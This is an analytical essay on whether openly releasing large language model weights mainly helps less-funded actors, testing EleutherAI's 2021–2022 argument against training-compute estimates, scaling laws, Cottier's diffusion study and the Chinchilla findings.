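# Who gains from an open release of a large language model: the argument that it mainly helps those with less funding

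## What is handed over when a language model is released openly?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. How capable it is depends mostly on its weights, a very long list of numbers that the developer produces by training. In an open release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, with or without the code and data used to produce them. Other developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access. AI researchers have long disagreed about which practice is better, and much of the disagreement is about who gains from an open release.

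EleutherAI, a research collective that published several of the largest open models of 2021 and 2022, argued that its releases would mainly help people with less money and infrastructure, since well-funded laboratories already had better models and already knew that building larger ones works. A well-funded laboratory here is one that can pay to train a model at or near the frontier, meaning the most capable models that exist at a given time, released or not. A less-funded actor can run or adapt a model but cannot pay to train a comparable one. Whether EleutherAI was right depends a good deal on what a release includes and what each part cost to make.

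### Training, running and fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The computation is a long series of multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers in it are the model's parameters, and their values after training are called the weights.

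Training sets the values of the model's parameters. The training program runs the model over existing text, compares the computed probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and running the model only involves computing probabilities from the input text.

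Fine-tuning continues training from a model's finished weights on a smaller set of examples, at a small fraction of the original cost. Such a set typically contains thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. GPT-3 itself was trained on 300 billion tokens.

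Training a language model takes far more computing power than running it. Brown and colleagues estimated that producing 100 pages of text with GPT-3 takes about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, a few cents' worth of electricity. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI's largest model of the period, on 96 data-centre graphics processors for 1,830 hours. The finished model runs on two high-end consumer graphics cards, because its 20 billion weights fill only about 40 gigabytes at two bytes each. Fine-tuning it takes considerably more hardware than running it, but anyone who downloads the weights avoids the original 1,830 hours of training.

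### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that go into training a model. A simple rule gives a good estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing a token takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, which adds four. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues used this estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). It leaves out the attention operation, which Brown and colleagues put at typically less than 10% of the total compute for the models they analysed.

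GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Brown and colleagues report 3.14 × 10²³ because the exact parameter count is slightly below 175 billion.

According to the training settings for GPT-NeoX-20B, the team ran 150,000 steps, each using 1,538 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 3.15 million tokens. The total is about 472 billion tokens, so the training compute is 6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × (4.72 × 10¹¹), or about 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 18% of GPT-3's figure. As a check, 96 processors, each running at the reported 117 trillion operations per second for 1,830 hours, perform about 7.4 × 10²² operations. This second estimate is some 30% higher, probably because of recomputation. The published settings show that the team recomputed intermediate results to save memory, which raises the six in the rule to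 about eight.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Google's PaLM. That is about 44 times the compute of EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, a model from the same year.

### Scaling laws and GPT-3

A scaling law is a measured regularity by which a model's error falls predictably as parameters, data and compute grow. The error in question is the loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that, with ample data, the loss L follows

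L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076

where N₀ is a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³ that depends on the vocabulary and on how the text is split into tokens. Because the exponent is small, progress is slow but steady: doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. Going from 1.5 billion parameters to 175 billion should take the loss from about 2.30 to about 1.60. In terms of probability, the model would go from giving the right token about one chance in ten, on a geometric average, to about one in five. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for data and for compute, and they advised spending most of any extra compute on larger models (advice that the 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla corrected in favour of more data).

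GPT-3 tested this regularity far outside the range of the original measurements, with more than a hundred times the parameters of its predecessor GPT-2 and almost the same design. The loss followed the predicted curve, with slight deviations, as compute grew by another two orders of magnitude. GPT-3 also scored 86.4% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, where the previous best was 68.0%. Brown and colleagues cite earlier researchers who had gained only 1.5% on that test from doubling model size, and who had concluded that growing hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward".

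The larger surprise was that GPT-3 could do tasks without fine-tuning. Users could put a few worked examples into the input text, and the model would continue the pattern. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, it scored 71.2% this way, while the best fine-tuned model that also worked without looking anything up scored 60.5%. It remained poor at some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, records that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data.

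The paper therefore gave every reader all of the feasibility knowledge, the knowledge that a result can be reached at all, in this case that larger language models become much more capable. It gave them only some of the implementation knowledge, the knowledge of how to build the model, including the code, settings, data preparation and engineering skill. One workshop participant compared the work to large particle-accelerator experiments, which need many people with different expertise, and a paper conveys only part of what such a team knows.

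### Five things a developer can disclose

A developer releasing a model can share any of the result, the method details, the training code, the data and the weights without the others, and each gives other developers something different. Diffusion is the spread of models, code, data and methods from one developer to others.

Someone who is given only the results learns that a model of a given size can reach given scores. They can then decide that a similar project is worth paying for, but they cannot run anything.

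Publishing the details of a training method spares other developers some experiments. Black and colleagues could not practically search for good settings for their 20-billion-parameter model. The GPT-3 paper had listed the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) for eight model sizes, so they chose a value between those for 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. They also used the largest model's batch size. When a developer keeps good methods secret, others may need more hardware to match its results. The compute-efficiency factor measures this advantage as the number of times more compute an ordinary developer would need for the same result.

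Training code saves engineering time, especially the work of splitting one model across many processors. EleutherAI, for example, built its code on two published libraries, Megatron and DeepSpeed. Anyone who trains a model with released code still has to pay for the compute.

A recipient can train another model on released data, as the developers of the commercial model Jurassic-1 told Black and colleagues they had done with EleutherAI's dataset. A recipient can also examine the data to find out where a model's behaviour comes from. Black and colleagues point to work by Razeghi and others showing that GPT-J, an earlier EleutherAI model, did better on sums that appeared more often in its training data. They could not check whether this holds for GPT-3, because OpenAI had not released the data.

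The weights are the product of all the spending on compute. Whoever has them can run the model, fine-tune it for any purpose and study its inner workings, and the developer cannot take the copies back. The weights do not provide a way to train the next model from scratch, and they need working software to be usable. Megatron-11B, whose weights were public before those of GPT-NeoX-20B, came with code that did not work, and Black and colleagues never got it to run.

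### A paper, a paid service and an open release

Around 2022, most large models reached the public as papers or as paid services. The table compares OpenAI's release of GPT-3 with EleutherAI's release of GPT-NeoX-20B.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-NeoX-20B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Scores for eight model sizes | Scores, with the evaluation code |
| Method details | Main settings and data mixture | Full configuration file |
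| Training code | Not public | Public |
| Data | Description only | Public |
| Weights | Not public; paid access | Public, with a saved copy for every 1,000 training steps |

If a developer publishes a paper about a model without releasing the weights, outsiders may be able to read about the model but not use it. Stella Biderman gave the example of Minerva in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum. Google announced Minerva, a mathematics model, in June 2022, but mathematicians could not use it. Academics who had helped Google build a second model on top of it lost access when the project ended.

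With paid access, the customer sends text through an interface (an API) and gets the model's output, while the weights stay with the company. This is often the cheapest way to use a strong model. Customers can also train another, usually weaker, model on the outputs, which is called distillation. But the company decides what the customer may see and do. Black and colleagues tested GPT-3 only without worked examples in the input, because they could not pay for more tests. They also had to rely on an outside estimate of the sizes of the models on sale, which OpenAI had not confirmed. Biderman added that companies regularly suspend the accounts of researchers who probe a model's limits, though as EleutherAI's executive director she was not a neutral source.

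Open releases also differ in how much they disclose. Biderman described a trend of companies still publishing weights but no longer disclosing essential details of training. Someone who downloads such a model can run and fine-tune it as freely as any other, but cannot search the training data or repeat the training.

### EleutherAI

In July 2020, two months after the GPT-3 paper, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI as a server on the chat platform Discord for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), an account by members of the group, describes the early participants as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. They worked unpaid, and anyone could join.

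EleutherAI first published a dataset, the Pile, at the end of 2020. It contained over 825 gibibytes of text from 22 sources, including scientific papers, books, program code and web pages. In 2021 the group released GPT-Neo, in versions with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and then GPT-J, with 6 billion. GPT-NeoX-20B came out in early 2022. Phang and colleagues report that each was the largest publicly available English model of its type at release, though they exclude Megatron-11B because it performed so badly. None was as large as the largest GPT-3 model. The cloud company CoreWeave provided the processors for GPT-NeoX-20B, so even this release depended on outside hardware. EleutherAI said its motive was to give access to researchers outside the large companies. It judged this benefit greater than the risk of speeding up capabilities research, which aims to raise the best achievable performance.

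EleutherAI became a non-profit research institute in early 2023 and has 15 full- and part-time staff as of 2026. Its website lists three aims: to advance research on how open models work inside and how to make them behave as intended, to ensure that more than a handful of companies can study such models, and to educate people about the technology's capabilities and risks. As other developers began to publish large models, the institute moved from supplying models towards studying them. Some of its current work is on safeguards that still hold after someone downloads and fine-tunes the weights.

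## What did EleutherAI argue, and does the argument hang together?

EleutherAI made its case in two texts. In June 2021, while still trying to replicate GPT-3, the group published a blog post titled *Why Release a Large Language Model?* Connor Leahy wrote it, according to the reference list of the GPT-NeoX-20B paper. Black and colleagues returned to the subject in an appendix to that paper in April 2022. Both texts defend releasing the group's models, but they address different harms, and only the appendix contains the full claim that a release mainly helps people with less money.

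### The 2021 post

Leahy put safety research first. He thought the first AI able to transform society might well be a scaled-up version of existing language models, with no radically new idea behind it, so he argued that researchers should study such models before they become dangerous. Some of that work, such as finding out how a model computes its outputs, requires the weights, and some of the abilities worth studying appear only in large models. Leahy was also confident that models the size of GPT-3 could not cause a catastrophe, because GPT-3 already existed and none had followed.

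On secrecy, Leahy wrote that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3's release happened the moment OpenAI published the paper, because the paper showed how simple such a model is to build. He borrowed a saying about the atomic bomb, that "the only secret was that it was possible". He argued that any well-funded organisation could buy the same capability if the scaling laws continued to hold, and that OpenAI itself had estimated its lead over imitators at six months or so at best. He listed six projects already under way elsewhere. He also offered EleutherAI as evidence, since if volunteers could put together such a model in their free time on donated hardware, "just about anyone can". He expected a very small share of actors to do nearly all the harm and thought nobody could keep the technology from them, so he concluded that the best course was to let everyone else study and use it.

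Leahy also argued that withholding language models would do little to protect public debate from propaganda, because troll farms were already cheap and easy to run. His argument implies that propagandists gain little from a new tool when they already have a good substitute.

Leahy did not define damage or explain how to count it, so his 99% is best read as "nearly all". The volunteers' work is also weaker evidence than it sounds that "just about anyone" could train a model like GPT-3. EleutherAI's largest model of 2021, GPT-J, had about one-thirtieth of GPT-3's parameters, and even the later GPT-NeoX-20B took only 18% of GPT-3's training compute. Earlier in 2021, Leahy had told VentureBeat that replicating GPT-3 was "very, very hard, but not impossible" for a group of smart people with "unreasonable amounts of computer hardware". By then the team had worked out that, even with Google's generous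 loan of chips, training a model like GPT-3 would take more than two years.

### The 2022 appendix

The 2021 post is mostly about dangerous people acquiring a capability. In the appendix to the GPT-NeoX-20B paper, Black and colleagues addressed the worry that an open model would speed up capabilities research. They gave two reasons for expecting theirs to contribute little. The organisations pursuing that research most aggressively already had more powerful models, and the most important knowledge behind the research was that scaling language models was possible at all. They called the implementation "very fungible", meaning that one team's version can stand in for another's, and cited the many groups that had built large models in the previous two years. They therefore expected the release to benefit mainly people with less funding and infrastructure, and called this difference in benefit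 a key factor in their decision.

By Black and colleagues' count, GPT-NeoX-20B was only the 13th-largest dense language model (a dense model uses every parameter to process every token). Of the twelve larger ones, outsiders could use only GPT-3, and only as a paid service. This is good evidence that the leading laboratories were ahead. There is weaker evidence that knowing such models were feasible mattered most. For that claim, Black and colleagues cited the 2021 post and an article by Leahy and Stella Biderman, both written by EleutherAI's own members.

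Before the appendix appeared, Leahy had already told VentureBeat that cheap, convincing machine-made text was coming whether or not EleutherAI released anything, and that the most the group could do was give "low-resource users, especially academics" a chance to study the technology. The appendix added the claim that the large laboratories would gain little from the release.

### The premises

Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

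1. The leading laboratories already have better models than the one released.
2. Feasibility knowledge is what drives capabilities research most, and the GPT-3 paper made it public.
3. Implementations are interchangeable, as the many independent builds show, so one more adds little.
4. The gain from a release therefore goes mainly to less-funded actors.
5. That gain is good on balance.

The claims about better models, feasibility and interchangeable implementations explain why strong laboratories gain little from the release, but not why anyone else gains much. If almost anyone can build such a model, the release adds little for anyone, and there is little benefit to weigh against the risks. A release can help less-funded actors only if it provides something they lack.

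The argument is consistent, but only if "anyone can build it" means anyone with enough money, and the people who benefit from a release are those without it. Knowledge of how to build a large model may be public, but training one takes expensive compute, and releasing the weights spares others that expense. EleutherAI's members evidently saw it this way. Black and colleagues observed that training requires engineering and capital investment beyond the reach of small laboratories and independent researchers. In a 2022 podcast interview, Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, Leahy called compute the biggest bottleneck. He explained that using a finished model costs much less than building one, so EleutherAI could pay the cost of building it once on behalf of many researchers.

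This repair depends on skill being easy to come by, and the members' own statements give that less support. In the same interview, Leahy estimated that only a few dozen people really knew how to build these models in 2020, all of them inside large corporations, and perhaps a few hundred by 2022. He compared the work to alchemy. Biderman told the Senate forum that EleutherAI had taught staff at Oak Ridge National Laboratory about large language models and helped them train such models on the Summit and Frontier supercomputers. She was asking for public funding at the time and had reason to stress her group's expertise. Oak Ridge had some of the most powerful computers in the world, so it was short of experience rather than money. An organisation like this can gain a good deal from an open release that comes with working code.

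But Leahy also said that the engineering had become easier because Nvidia, Microsoft and Facebook had published their own software for training large models. To the extent that he was right, a newcomer with money could get much of what it needed from those companies, and EleutherAI's code made less difference.

The premise about feasibility has a further problem. Even if learning that scaling works was the most important step, every serious developer had known it for almost two years by April 2022, so it cannot explain why some were behind others. Those developers were held back by something else, such as a lack of compute, data, skill or a better method. The premise is a reason to think that the GPT-3 paper did a lot to speed up the field. It is little help in estimating how much a later release would add, because that depends on what the recipients still lack at that date.

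The last premise is a value judgement. To support it, Black and colleagues observed that the large laboratories employed far fewer people focused on ethics and alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) than on new capabilities, and they hoped that outside researchers would make up the difference. They also cited seven works on the limits and ethics of language models that earlier public releases had made possible. These works show that the benefit is real, but not that it outweighs the harm, since anyone can download the weights for any purpose and the team did not estimate what share of users would do harm.

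### How much does each actor gain?

A simple rule makes the reasoning easier to check. An actor's gain from released weights is the quality of the best model it can use after the release minus the quality of the best model it could use before. If B is the quality of the best model it could use before, and R the quality of the released model, then for an actor able to run the released model

gain = max(0, R − B)

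The gain is never negative, because nobody has to use the new model. It is zero for anyone who already has something as good, and anyone who cannot run the released model gains nothing from it directly.

The table applies the rule to GPT-NeoX-20B, using parameter count as a rough stand-in for quality. It counts only models whose weights the actor can hold. Before the release, the largest comparable English model with public weights was one of Facebook's FairSeq models, with 13 billion parameters.

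| Actor | Best before | Best after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with a GPT-3-class model | 175 billion | 175 billion | None |
| Second-rank company with no large model of its own | 13 billion | 20 billion | 7 billion, until it trains its own |
| University group with two suitable graphics cards | 13 billion | 20 billion | 7 billion, for longer |
| Person without suitable hardware | A small model | The same small model | None directly |

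The laboratory would gain little from the release, as Black and colleagues said. It already has the weights of a better model and can use them to do everything the release would allow.

The second-rank company is a harder case for the argument. It could afford to train a model of this size but has not done so, and the release saves it the whole training run, plus the 920 hours EleutherAI spent on the same machines for scaling, testing and evaluation. Black and colleagues would presumably answer that the company could have built its own model anyway. That makes its gain temporary, but getting a model a few months earlier may matter a great deal to a company. At least one company, CoreWeave, did benefit. It lent EleutherAI the hardware in return for an open model that its customers could use. When EleutherAI announced GPT-NeoX-20B, a week before publishing the weights, people could already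 try it on GooseAI, a service run by CoreWeave and another company, Anlatan.

The university group gains as much as the company in the table, and for longer, because it cannot train a replacement. According to Biderman, more than a year later no academic institution in the United States had trained a language model with 20 billion or more parameters, although five in France, China and the United Arab Emirates had. But the size of the gain depends on what others have released. In tests by Black and colleagues, GPT-NeoX-20B did better than the 13-billion-parameter FairSeq model on 22 of 32 tasks and worse on four, with six too close to call. If Facebook had not released that model, the natural comparison would have been GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and the gain would have looked larger.

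How much a group gains also depends on its purpose, so the rule has to be worked out separately for each one. The university group could pay to use GPT-3, which was much larger than anything in the table's last three rows. If a study needs only the text a model produces, the release might only save the group some money. But paid access to GPT-3 is of no use for studying a model's inner workings, so there the group still gets the full benefit of the release.

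People without suitable hardware cannot use the weights themselves. A hosting service can run the model for them, but then they are a company's customers again, and they gain only if the service is cheaper or less restrictive than GPT-3's. Black and colleagues acknowledged that truly widespread access to language models also requires widespread access to computing infrastructure, and they invited researchers without it to ask for help.

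The gain is greatest for people who can afford to run a model but not to train one, so it does not simply rise as funding falls. A bigger release may help fewer of these people. The GPT-3-sized model EleutherAI originally planned would have had 350 to 700 gigabytes of weights, according to VentureBeat, far too much for two graphics cards. The group intended to follow it with a distilled version about a tenth of the size. Until that appeared, companies with their own servers would have gained much more than most university groups.

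### Methods and competitive pressure

The rule covers only the use of the weights, which are worth least to the richest laboratories. A laboratory with a better model may still learn from the code, data and experiments that come with a release. For example, Black and colleagues ran two parts of each layer in parallel instead of in sequence. In an earlier EleutherAI codebase, this had made training 15% faster with a similar loss. That increase in speed cuts training time by about 13%, which is worth more to laboratories that spend more on training. PaLM's training used roughly 44 times as much compute as GPT-NeoX-20B's, so if the same percentage saving held at that scale, it would save roughly 44 times as much compute.

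Biderman's later testimony makes this gap more noticeable. She told the forum that open researchers had always been the core source of innovation in AI, and that the key components of every large language model, including improvements in training efficiency, came from openly published work. If so, well-funded laboratories have gained a great deal from openness. Her statement is compatible with the appendix only if they gained from published methods and not from published weights. The distinction is fair, since EleutherAI could have published its methods without its weights, but its releases contained both.

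A release can also change what a leading laboratory does, even if the laboratory has no use for the released model. If customers move to a free model for simple work, a company that sells access has a reason to bring out a stronger model sooner. Under the rule, that company gains nothing, even though capabilities research has sped up. Neither of EleutherAI's texts contains an estimate of this effect. If Leahy was right that such models were becoming cheap anyway, one more release would not have added much pressure.

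### The limits the authors set

Black and colleagues wrote that their argument for releasing GPT-NeoX-20B "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release", and that anyone releasing powerful models should think carefully about what to release, how and when. The most important circumstance was that the model was well behind the best ones. If a released model is better than anything the leading laboratories have, those laboratories gain too, and the claim that the benefit goes mainly to others fails at the first premise.

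In 2021, EleutherAI said it would not release a truly unprecedented model, such as one with a quadrillion parameters (about 5,700 times as many as GPT-3), because nobody could know what it might be able to do. For a model of GPT-3's size, Leahy relied on GPT-3's record of use without catastrophe. This was weaker evidence than he made it sound, because OpenAI had kept the weights and controlled access, and experience with a supervised service does not show what people will do with a model that nobody supervises.

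In 2022, people had some experience with models like any given model behind the frontier, because it was behind the frontier, so the two limits amounted to much the same thing, but they could differ. If the best closed models become dangerous, a somewhat weaker open model could be dangerous too, even if the developers of the closed models manage to control them. Leading laboratories would gain little from the open model, as the appendix says, but releasing it could still be a mistake.

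### What members said later

Leahy restated the argument in a 2022 interview with the Open Source Initiative, including the 99% figure and the refusal to release a quadrillion-parameter model. He objected to the common belief that EleutherAI wanted everything public, and said it had only ever judged that particular models were worth releasing for particular reasons. *Navigating the Open Source AI Landscape*, an overview on the forum LessWrong, also describes EleutherAI as avoiding releases that would push the frontier and keeping some of its discoveries private.

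Leahy was less certain in the interview than in the post, where the group was "quite certain" that releasing a model would be good for society. He said that some downstream effects of EleutherAI "may not have been a good idea", without saying which. He thought people might use the models for spam, or for something bad he had not thought of. He still thought the optimists had a somewhat better case about the language models of the day. He also noted that other groups had by then published models of GPT-3's size, so EleutherAI's own were no longer the largest that outsiders could download.

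He had meanwhile founded Conjecture, a company working on AI safety, with Sid Black. The Decoder reported that Biderman took over as executive director when EleutherAI became a non-profit institute in early 2023. Her Senate statement defends openness more broadly than the appendix does. She argued that outsiders need training data and evaluation code to check what companies claim about their models, and that hiding a model behind a paid service conceals its dangers without removing them. She also wanted the government to pay for more computing power for universities, which fits the view that less-funded researchers lack money. But EleutherAI never named money as the only obstacle. It mentioned engineering alongside capital in the appendix, and as of 2026 it attributes the dominance of a few companies to high costs and to the "unusual skill set" the work requires.

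Leahy's views on restraint seem to have changed more than his views on the early releases. In 2021 he thought it futile to try to keep language models from bad actors, and in the 2022 interview he called it hopeless to tell people not to develop AI, because it was too profitable. By 2026 he was US director of ControlAI, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. CEOInterviews' *The Ideology Behind AI* (2026) lists a podcast in which he argues against any attempt to build superintelligence, and on the Modern CTO podcast he discussed why banning it outright might be the safest path. Such a ban would have to stop well-funded developers, which he had thought impossible for models like GPT-3. The two positions can be reconciled, since how to build GPT-3 was already public knowledge in 2021, whereas nobody has yet built a superintelligence. He can also oppose superintelligence without thinking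 it was wrong to release GPT-Neo or GPT-J.

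## Was knowing that scaling works the decisive secret?

EleutherAI's argument depends heavily on the claim that the most valuable thing OpenAI gave away in 2020 was the news that GPT-3 worked. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, written in 2022 for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, helps test this claim by examining what other developers did after hearing that news and what had held them back before.

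### How Cottier studied the question

Cottier wrote case studies of nine language models, including GPT-3. Seven of the models met his definition of "GPT-3-like", which covers dense text-predicting models trained with at least 10²³ FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's training compute. He also consulted about 30 experts by interview or email. Around 17 had worked on large language models, and the others studied AI governance. The project took about 500 hours, most of it between April and August 2022.

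Many of the figures are Cottier's own estimates, which he usually gave as a range he thought 90% likely to contain the true value. He warned that these ranges often span a factor of ten, that he was generalising from a few cases in one narrow field, and that many of his main conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on evidence. He had a master's degree in AI but had not trained models of this size. The manager who reviewed the whole text was not an expert on the subject either.

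Where he supports EleutherAI's premise, he does so despite disagreeing with what the group did. He thought the spread of AI technology could bring dangerous systems sooner, and he advised developers against publishing large new datasets.

### What DeepMind and Google lacked

Cottier concluded that before the GPT-3 paper, Google's AI laboratories and DeepMind already had the engineers, the computing power and the ability to collect the data, but lacked the insight that large language models are very useful and improve predictably with size. Once they had it, they built Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM. He did not think anything else published about GPT-3 significantly affected them.

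| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | Kaplan and colleagues publish their scaling laws |
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper |
| December 2020 | DeepMind finishes Gopher but does not announce it |
| June 2021 | EleutherAI publishes its post on releasing models |
| December 2021 | DeepMind publishes the Gopher paper |
| February 2022 | EleutherAI releases GPT-NeoX-20B |
| March 2022 | DeepMind publishes the Chinchilla paper |
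| May 2022 | Meta publishes OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3 |

DeepMind finished Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model that was better than GPT-3, only seven months after the GPT-3 paper. That is quick for a project of this size, and it fits the view that DeepMind was missing little besides the knowledge that scaling works. But Cottier estimated that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper about four months earlier, which would make its lead about eleven months. He also estimated that DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for about nine months. Both delays seemed to him partly meant to slow wide access to a powerful model.

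The seven months would also fit if DeepMind was already heading the same way. Cottier thought that DeepMind was beginning to see the full significance of scaling when GPT-3 appeared. Google was paying less attention, and by his estimate it took 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with PaLM. Staff at both companies could read the GPT-3 paper on the day it came out, so access to the information cannot explain why Google took eleven months longer. PaLM used about eight times GPT-3's training compute, which may account for some of the gap. Cottier attributed the gap to attention, because a published result has little effect until someone with a budget takes it seriously.

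This helps explain why he ranked publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the strongest accelerator, ahead of donated computing power and free software for training large models. He thought the excitement around OpenAI's paid service had sped up imitation considerably. If so, Leahy's claim that more than 99% of the damage happened the moment the paper came out is too strong, because some of the effect came later, when people outside the field could try the model. But OpenAI did not have to release any weights for this to happen, and that part of Leahy's claim matters most for EleutherAI's argument.

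Cottier also estimated that if OpenAI had not published the relevant papers, it would have taken about six months (with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months) for any other developer to discover either a model with GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it. This estimate makes more sense for the scaling laws than for a finished model, since DeepMind needed seven months to build Gopher even with the GPT-3 paper. If the estimate refers to the scaling laws, DeepMind might have had Gopher around the middle of 2021 without the papers, instead of in December 2020.

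So the secret was important but would not have lasted long. Even the upper end of Cottier's interval, counted from May 2020, ends in November 2021, three months before EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B. One rediscovery would not have informed everyone, though, since a second developer could have kept quiet about its results, as DeepMind did about Gopher for a year.

### What GPT-3 added to earlier evidence

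If someone else would probably have found the secret within months, much of it must have been visible already. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, could do some tasks without any training for them. Kaplan and colleagues had published their scaling laws four months before the GPT-3 paper. Nvidia and Microsoft had already trained models several times the size of GPT-2. In 2021, EleutherAI cited both projects among its evidence that well-funded developers were acquiring GPT-3's capabilities, but both began before GPT-3 was public, so they are poor evidence that its paper led developers to race to build large models.

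But a company deciding whether to spend millions of dollars on a larger model needed to know whether it would be useful. The scaling laws predict a model's loss, and a reader of Kaplan and colleagues could not tell from a lower loss whether a larger model could translate a sentence or answer a question. There was also evidence against scaling, such as the small gain on LAMBADA that earlier researchers had got from doubling model size.

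Brown and colleagues supplied this missing evidence. They trained a series of models, from 125 million parameters up to GPT-3's 175 billion, and tested each with zero, one, and several worked examples in the input. On most tasks, scores rose fairly smoothly with size. Larger models also tended to benefit more from the examples, so they seemed to be better at picking up a new task from the input. These results gave readers some reason to expect further gains from the next increase in size. They also checked whether GPT-3's training data contained the test questions. They found that this overlap had little effect on most tests, and marked or withheld the results where it might have raised the scores.

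In October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met for a workshop on GPT-3. According to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, one participant said that the way capabilities grow with scale "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics". Several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3's size. The organisers still listed the limits of scaling, and why it helps so much, as open research questions. Scaling had looked promising before GPT-3, and GPT-3 made it a reasonable investment for a rich company, but how far the trend would continue was still unknown.

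### Where the six-month lead came from

EleutherAI's 2021 post gave OpenAI a lead of six months at best. That estimate probably comes from the same workshop, where participants suggested that developers "may only have a six- to nine-month advantage" before others could reproduce their results. The workshop's report came out four months before the post.

If this is the source, EleutherAI changed it in two ways. It turned the lower end of a range into the upper limit, and it credited OpenAI with a suggestion from unnamed participants. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what they heard but not who said it, so a reader of *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* cannot tell whether the estimate came from OpenAI staff. Crediting OpenAI is an understandable mistake, because two of the report's four authors had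 ties to the company. Miles Brundage worked there, and Jack Clark had done his part of the work while employed there. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) also describes the event as a workshop of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence that included researchers from OpenAI.

Cottier's estimate of six months without the papers doesn't independently support the workshop's range either, because Brundage and Clark were among the people who gave him feedback. The two figures also measure different things, since the workshop participants discussed how soon others could copy a published result, while Cottier estimated how soon others would have discovered it without publication.

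The forecast of six to nine months was very accurate for the strongest competitor. DeepMind finished Gopher two months after the workshop, although nobody outside DeepMind could have known this when EleutherAI wrote its post. For others, the range was much too short. By Cottier's count, the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, which came 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. It was also the first GPT-3-like model whose weights many outside researchers could get, though they had to apply.

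The participants widely agreed that the leading developers should use their short lead, while few others had such models, to set responsible norms for the field. EleutherAI instead saw the short lead as a reason to think that withholding models was futile. But when EleutherAI wrote about bad actors, it was partly trying to answer how long secrecy could keep a model from a group with no computing budget, and a seven-month lead over DeepMind is little evidence of that.

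### Why the insight was not enough for everyone else

EleutherAI acted on the news within two months but never had the hardware to train a model of GPT-3's size. Cottier found that access to compute was the main obstacle to developing GPT-3-like models, followed by the difficulty of finding people with the right expertise. He did not consider data or algorithmic insights significant bottlenecks, because data cost far less than compute and most of the insights became public. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* also noted that only a few well-resourced organisations could afford to develop such a model.

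In early 2021, EleutherAI acknowledged to VentureBeat that OpenAI had withheld some key details of GPT-3's architecture. Cottier, by contrast, reported that the developers in all his case studies had published their architecture, training process and main settings. Both can be true if the published details weren't enough to build an exact copy but were enough to build a similar model, which was all EleutherAI needed.

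Black and colleagues claim that knowing scaling works mattered most. This seems true for the richest laboratories, which could act on that knowledge alone, but not for most developers in 2022, who lacked computing power. EleutherAI's argument that an open release mainly helps those with less funding depends on roughly this difference.

### Chinchilla and the knowledge of how to scale

A developer can know that larger models work better without knowing how large to make the next one. With a fixed amount of training compute, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more, and until 2022 almost everyone chose a poor balance. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and looked for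 the combination of model size and training tokens that gave the lowest loss at each level of compute.

Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows roughly as C^0.73, where C is the training compute. By that rule, a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training text should both grow as C^0.5, or about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the earlier error to extrapolation from the early part of training runs, which biased the advice towards large models whose training stops too soon.

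The corrected rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter. Putting D = 20N into the formula C = 6 × N × D gives C = 120 × N², so the best model size is

N = √(C / 120)

For GPT-3's compute of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, this comes to about 51 billion parameters and one trillion tokens. OpenAI had used more than three times as many parameters and less than a third as many tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter.

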